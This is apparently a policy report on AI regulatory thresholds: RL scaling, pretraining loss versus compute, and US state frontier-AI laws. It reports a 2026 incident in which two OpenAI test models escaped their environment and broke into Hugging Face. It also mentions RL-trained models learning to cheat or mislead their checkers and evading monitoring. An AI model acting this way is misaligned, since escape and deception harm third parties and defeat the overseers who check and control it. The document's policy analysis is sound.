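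In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. The average game score did not extrapolate well. They also rated agents as chess players are rated, by how often each outscored the others. This rating rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and could be forecast for up to a hundred times more compute. But in one game the best model size did not always grow with compute, and the researchers argue that a scaling law need not exist for every task. Pretraining has one objective, predicting text, whereas in reinforcement learning developers design a separate reward for each kind of task.

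In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing worthwhile gains. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives any feedback, and being told whether its answer was right provides at most one bit. In that case, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on learning, that partial credit could provide more information, and that learning whether an attempt succeeded may be more useful than learning the wording of a random web page.

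Pretraining on more text improved models at thousands of things their developers never had in mind, but Ord suspects that reinforcement learning may improve mainly the skills developers choose to train. If so, surprising new abilities would become rarer, which would weaken one reason for an early threshold, although deliberately trained skills could still be dangerous.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make better use of longer reasoning. On an OpenAI chart of o1's results in a mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute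 axis, and that Khatri and colleagues more than doubled the slope with a better algorithm. Reinforcement learning also enabled models to do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of reasoning.

### Adding the stages together

The simplest fix is to count compute from every training stage, as the European rules largely do. A developer then can't stay under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But this doesn't make the total a good measure of capability, because an operation in one stage can add far more capability than an operation in another.

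If o1's reasoning training took exactly a tenth of GPT-4o's compute, it would raise the total by 10 percent. But o1's gain on GPQA Diamond matches a ninefold increase in pretraining compute, which means adding eight times GPT-4o's compute. Each operation of reasoning training would therefore be worth 80 operations of pretraining. If half the gain, on a log scale, came from longer reasoning, the training alone would match a threefold increase, and each operation would be worth 20. On a writing test where o1 did not improve, each would be worth nothing. A regulator could give reinforcement learning a higher weight in the total, but no single weight would suit all these cases, and the right weight would fall as scores approached their ceiling.

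The amount of compute used for reasoning training is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its R1 model to reason, or 20 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues estimate 3.75 percent for R1-Zero, a closely related model, based on the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1 percent and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01 percent, yet both did well on tests. Their developers had first trained them on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so these percentages leave out most of the compute that produced their reasoning ability.

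Adding up compute across training stages matters more as reinforcement learning grows. Tripling reinforcement learning compute raises the total by about 2 percent if it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, but doubles the total if the two start equal. If developers all settle on a similar split between the stages, their models could again be ranked by total compute about as well as they used to be by pretraining compute.

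Early evidence suggests that there is a best way to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. These runs used at most about 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold, so the percentages may not apply to large language models.

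### Whether pretraining still decides

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model to work on, and the experiments support them. Shen and colleagues could predict a model's score after reinforcement learning from its loss beforehand, and the relationship became closer as they used more reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

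Pretraining may matter even more when a user can try repeatedly. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt, but did little to raise the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining often raised that chance more. Someone looking for a working cyberattack may need only one success, so a developer who does less pretraining doesn't necessarily end up with a safer model.

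OpenAI's 2025 releases are a harder test for this reply. GPT-4.5, released in February, had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and many people found it disappointing. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated from the scores of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as expected for its compute, or better. Pretraining still improved models, but reasoning training could now improve them with much less compute.

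GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it took less training compute across all stages. In the post's rough illustration, a company might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training methods. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI was also short of time, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments.

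Ranking the two models by total training compute therefore puts them in the wrong order, even though they came from the same company only six months apart. GPT-5 still needed a strong pretrained model, but not the largest one available. The compute figure for its final run also excludes much of what OpenAI spent to make the model possible. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

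The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models stayed below 6 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Despite this slow growth in compute, the best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change came roughly when companies turned to reasoning models.

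Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that laws built around pretraining would become less effective if progress came from other methods, because many more companies could then reach the frontier. These methods depend on a strong starting model, so companies working alone are less likely to get there, but a company can also start from a published model or learn from a rival's outputs.

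Epoch AI expected the gap between compute and capability to be temporary. Reasoning training was growing about tenfold every few months, and once it used about as much compute as pretraining, further growth would require more compute in total. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked the chips for a much larger pretraining run in 2025 and were building the data centres for one. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but there seems to be no public compute figure to confirm this.

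The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster than before, so the company has not given up on pretraining. But Kaplan reported that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

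## Measuring pretraining loss instead of compute

A regulator who relies on training compute has to assume that more compute produced a lower loss, and this assumption gets less reliable as methods improve. Measuring loss directly would make the assumption unnecessary. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

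Perplexity has replaced a crude count before, when it replaced vocabulary size as a measure of how difficult a speech recognition task is. Four IBM researchers introduced it for this purpose in 1977, according to DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026). Vocabulary size was a poor measure because a thousand-word task is much easier if some words nearly always follow certain others.

### OpenAI's losses and the proposed limits

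OpenAI tested 13 models as they stood at the end of pretraining. It used a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The table shows the levels Pachocki singled out, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the perplexity for each.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
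| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 and effective step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further abilities, not yet known |

All these losses are far below 1.69, the floor in the Chinchilla formula. They can be lower because that floor applies to DeepMind's training text and tokenizer, and code is generally more predictable than ordinary prose.

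Pachocki argues for measuring loss because it reflects how well a model can compress text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means better compression. OpenAI's code would take about 1.43 bits per token at a loss of 0.99 and about 1.10 at a loss of 0.76. In his view, most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, so progress in compression is the main thing to track. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

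As Kaplan summarises the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss would have to predict danger better than compute needs to, because reaching a loss limit would halt progress in pretraining, while reaching a compute threshold would only trigger notification and tests.

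However, nobody has derived a loss limit from evidence about danger, and Pachocki matched abilities to losses only in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, much like a compute threshold set just above the largest existing model.

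### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, analysed OpenAI's pretraining losses for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted.

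The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The earlier decline in loss was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as METR's slower trend line falls in three and a half years, and then barely changed. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4 in pretraining, although it came almost three years later.

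Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the faster pace and almost three years at the slower one, so it matters a lot whether the acceleration is real and will last.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text, and it may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. The same total error is then spread over fewer tokens, so GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old tokenizer. Real progress in 2024 would then barely have shown in the measured loss, though the tokenizer change can't explain the break in the curve in 2026.

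Another possibility is that newer models have trained on more code, which would make them better at predicting code than text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of models that anyone can download on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection of text. The three results were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to his conclusions. This makes the explanation less likely, though he could not test OpenAI's models.

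gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, codenamed Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements all at once and then put its unused computing power to work in a few larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat. If it is right, the rapid fall should slow once the backlog is used up.

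Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives the backlog explanation some support. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A company that had not stalled would have had less to catch up on. The backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, if it did.

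### Loss and capability in the same models

Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compares it with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

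| Model | Reasoning model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index score rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but comes third on the index. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Compute misranks GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the same way, so replacing compute with loss doesn't correct this kind of error.

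Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither is a reasoning model, so the table doesn't show that loss is irrelevant. Pretraining and later training both raised capability, but loss measures only the gains from pretraining. Pachocki notes that a model's chain of reasoning does not reduce its perplexity.

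According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The two sets of data overlap very little, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores. Outsiders also can't check the internal benchmarks.

### Why the capability indices did not follow

If loss and capability scores moved together, OpenAI's sudden drop in loss should have shown up in the scores. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, METR's two lines would give gains of about 8 points a year before February 2026 and 56 points a year afterwards. This is a crude calculation from one pair of models, but scores have not accelerated by anything close to sevenfold. According to Techkoll, METR found no break around that time in either the ECI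 or its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index.

Growth in the ECI had sped up almost two years earlier, in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that growth in the length of task a model can complete, as measured by METR, also sped up, by 40 percent, in October 2024. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat at the time. Capabilities improved fastest relative to loss while companies were developing reasoning models.

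Techkoll describes an explanation proposed on 5 December by three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. They suggest that models differ both in loss and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long answer can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss has hardly changed. The balance between these two factors has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. Capability could therefore have risen steadily, first mainly because models used long answers better and then mainly because loss fell.

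METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its full reports. Scoring the same models with a strict limit on answer length could test it. If the hypothesis is right, an index built from those scores should have risen more slowly in 2024 and 2025 and show a break in 2026.

Progress also accelerated at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts that began in 2024, points out that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar estimate for the AECI. METR thought AI had probably driven much of that gain, but had no decisive evidence.

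nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Each company would then have had one speed-up from the same cause. On this reading, the timing of reinforcement learning explains the changes in the index better than pretraining loss does.

### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much capability rises when loss stays the same. He used 19 downloadable reasoning models that developers released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one he took the loss of the pretrained model, adjusted so that tokenizers made no difference, and fitted a linear formula:

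ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Loss and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. The relationship is much closer than in Kaplan's table, probably because all 19 models are reasoning models. Kaplan's table mixes reasoning models with others, and the large difference in their later training hides the effect of loss.

The constant c, the rate at which scores rose at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models of the same period improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that if the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

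Ivanov is unsure that scores at a fixed loss would keep rising by 6.9 points a year under a limit. They might rise faster, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into later training. They could also rise more slowly, because downloadable models may have gained from training on the outputs of stronger models, whose developers would be under the same limit. Halving the pace of improvement could still be worthwhile, as he notes, but a company below the limit would keep getting more capable models.

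### What happens when loss becomes a limit

According to oaoage, Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by how they arrange training or format the evaluation. A company barred from going below a certain loss has a reason to make its loss look higher. For example, it could leave most code out of pretraining, measure the loss on code, and teach the model to program afterwards.

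In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, but it can still be extremely capable. A developer could raise the loss more subtly by moving a tenth of every real token's probability to a meaningless token that the system never displays. Loss would rise by 0.105, which would turn 0.76 into about 0.87, but the ranking of the real tokens and the answers users see would stay the same. An inspector with full access to the model would probably notice the change, but someone who saw only the reported loss would not.

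Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for achieving a result may learn to cheat or to mislead the people who check its work. A limit meant to allow more time for safety research could therefore make that research more necessary. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no established science of alignment yet.

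Anthropic plans to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than relying on loss alone. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep working with outside assessors. Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

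### Comparing losses between companies

A common limit on pretraining loss would require companies to measure loss on the same scale, but they use different tokenizers and test texts. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that models of equal capacity can therefore have very different losses.

Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, each with a total error of 240. If the first splits the code into 250 tokens and the second into 300, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.80, and only the second would appear to be close to OpenAI's most advanced models. Dividing the error by the number of characters gives 0.24 for both, so a regulator could solve this part of the problem by requiring companies to report loss per character. Ivanov made a similar correction.

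The choice of text is harder to standardise. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and one codebase may be more repetitive than the other. Companies could agree on a public test set, but it would soon end up in training data, and loss on text a model has already seen is a poor measure of how well it predicts new text. Ivanov avoided this by collecting text that appeared after his models' training data ended. A regulator could do the same for each new round of tests, or ask a neutral organisation to keep a test set secret, but either body would need access to the models.

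oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable for now. Even the slopes need to be compared carefully, because they depend on the number of tokens. If both models in the example reduce their total error by 30, loss falls by 0.12 for the model with fewer tokens and by 0.10 for the other. Comparing each company's current pace with its own earlier pace avoids this problem if the company has kept the same text and tokenizer.

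### Loss compared with compute

If a company finds better data or a better algorithm, its loss falls even if its compute stays the same, so a limit on loss, unlike one on compute, would not become outdated as methods improve. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason.

A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, but can measure its loss only once training is under way. The developer can forecast the loss from smaller models, as OpenAI did accurately for GPT-4, but a regulator would have to trust or repeat the private experiments behind the forecast. A limit on loss could still work during training, because the developer can test saved copies of the model and stop before the loss falls to the limit.

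Outsiders can also work out compute from hardware, but they can't work out loss without knowing how good the developer's data and methods are. So a cloud company could report a customer's compute to a regulator but not the customer's loss.

OpenAI's published curves plot loss against date, but Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop in 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. A regulator could get both loss and compute figures by using compute to decide which developers have to report, then requiring them to disclose loss alongside the results of capability tests.

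## US laws since SB 1047 and which models they cover

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. All three laws kept SB 1047's figure of 10^26 operations.

The three laws require less than SB 1047 would have. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as built around transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls this the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

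### The shared definition

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the California Department of Technology. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks.

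A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a transparency report for each model it releases. A developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has to publish a high-level report. The law doesn't set a level of safety that either kind of developer's models must meet.

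| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for heavier duties | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Yearly review of the definitions |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Incident reports within 72 hours, against 15 days in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Audits by third parties |

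New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) identifies Illinois's audit requirement as the main difference between its law and those of the other two states. Audits make the choice of threshold more important, because auditing a harmless model costs more than reporting on one.

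### What lawmakers added to the compute threshold

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This prevents a developer from staying below the threshold by moving compute out of pretraining. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model, although neither stage alone reaches 10^26. But like the European total, SB 53's total gives no extra weight to reasoning training and leaves out the compute used for longer reasoning after release.

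Another clause protects companies that build on someone else's model. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A startup that downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^23 is therefore exempt, and so is a company that adds 9 × 10^25, which could change the model a great deal. SB 1047 would have treated the second company as a developer if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

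New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. All three states now exclude student models trained with less than 10^26 operations, however strong the teacher model is.

The revenue test addresses a different concern, that more and more companies can afford a fixed number of operations. A California committee added a $100 million revenue test in July 2025 to avoid overburdening small startups, according to that month's analysis for the California Assembly. The final law raised the amount to $500 million. New York first defined large developers by their spending on computing, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. An amendment replaced those thresholds with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New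 York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The same amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it indicates very little about the model. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product to sell could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties. California's legislature recognized part of this problem. It acknowledged in one of SB 53's findings (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

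### The yearly review

The number of models above any fixed threshold will probably grow quickly. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful exceed 10^26 operations now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

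SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier of AI development. The department can't change the compute threshold itself, so the legislature would have to pass another law. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold.

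The department must consider international standards and federal law, how simple the definition is, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether a developer can find out before training that the law will apply. These criteria favour compute over benchmark scores and loss. Capability is not itself one of the criteria, although it is presumably part of what "frontier" means.

The review could still lead to a different kind of test. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies to cover as one of the choices California still has to make. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, so the first definition could be revised. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also argues for a definition that changes with the technology, and warns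 that one that is too broad would burden relatively benign models.

In December 2026, a month before the first review was due, Anthropic gave a reason to lower the threshold. Most people who had expected it to change thought it would rise.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had taken much less. The same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper, explained what this meant for regulation.

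McCandlish said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. So compute had tracked frontier progress less closely than people expected. He added that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

Citing a clarification by McCandlish, backslashN (2026) reports in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training, so they cover roughly the same training as the state laws count. A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is, and the law requires no transparency report for it. Anthropic presumably remains a large frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models used more compute.

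The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders could estimate training compute. In a reply to that post, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov says he had put the initial training of Claude Opus 4.x at 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks the versions from 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0, were below 10^26. Most laboratories keep their compute secret for competitive reasons, so the public can't tell which models the laws cover, though a regulator with legal powers could demand the chip records.

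Part of the difficulty is that operations differ in precision. Training programs can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. The same chips running for the same time could therefore perform 2.5 × 10^25 16-bit operations or 1.1 × 10^26 8-bit operations. SB 53 counts both equally, so the choice of format alone could put a model above the threshold without making it four times better.

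### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that no California rule required the disclosure. McCandlish later said that relying only on the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute had left the incident outside regulation.

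The law and the public facts give this explanation little support. OpenAI was almost certainly a large frontier developer already, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 operations to pretrain, and OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. It was therefore subject to SB 53 regardless of how much compute the two escaped models took to train.

The compute used to train those two models could still matter, because the incident rules apply to frontier models. If both were trained with less than 10^26 operations, McCandlish would have a point. But neither model's training compute is public, and he acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data.

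The type of harm was a more obvious obstacle. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Reportable incidents under SB 53 include losing control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposes another company's data does not clearly fit either description. Even with a compute threshold of 10^25, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report under the same list of incidents.

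In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Neither change would alter the compute threshold. SB 53 would need little rewording to cover models at this stage, since its definition of a frontier developer already includes a company that has only started training one.

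Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. That bill's threshold was also 10^26 operations, so if McCandlish is right about the two models, it would not have covered them either. Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September he ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

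### 10^25 or 10^26

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more strong models between the two thresholds.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which is described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine frontier models periodically and report any catastrophic risk to the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. Compute would only help decide which models are evaluated, and blocking one would require evidence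 of danger. This is close to the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler recommend, and it makes a low compute threshold easier to defend than if crossing it led directly to a ban.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. In October he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on 30 November that leading models use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold, and that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would.

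Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure contradicted that figure for most of its own models. Those models each used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than a tenth of 10^27 and less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks may be closer for the largest models. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, which would be 30 times the threshold, and guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27, or 150 times the threshold. These are one outsider's guesses, and he has just had to revise his earlier ones. Other companies may also use more compute than Anthropic for a similar result.

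Whether Sacks is right about small firms depends more on the revenue test than on the number of operations. The optimistic estimate for 2024 puts the computing cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, which many startups can raise. If crossing the threshold alone triggered audits, he would be right that the law would reach well beyond the leading laboratories. But nearly all of those startups would escape the heavier duties if the bill defined a large developer by revenue above $500 million, as the states do.

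Erben and colleagues propose raising Europe's training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure counts against this, because the higher threshold would leave out some leading models.

### Laws without a compute test

Michigan's House Bill 4668 would use spending instead of compute, covering any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation is more concerned that every state will choose its own definition, and suggests SB 53 as a common template despite its flaws.

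One advantage of a spending test is that a company's yearly spending can include its research experiments. A laboratory that spends heavily on research and then trains a strong model cheaply could therefore fall under Michigan's bill but outside SB 53. However, Michigan's $5 million threshold for a single model is still tied to compute. At the 2024 price, that amount buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than Anthropic's proposed threshold, and it will buy more each year as chips improve.

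McCandlish wants regulators to keep using compute, which he still considers essential to AI development, but also to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Newsom made a similar demand when he vetoed SB 1047. However, compute and money are still the easiest things to measure before a training run begins.

### A threshold fitted to known models

In 2024, Wiener defended 10^26 operations as a threshold above the training compute of every known model. Scaling research gave him good reason to expect that models above the threshold would be generally more capable.

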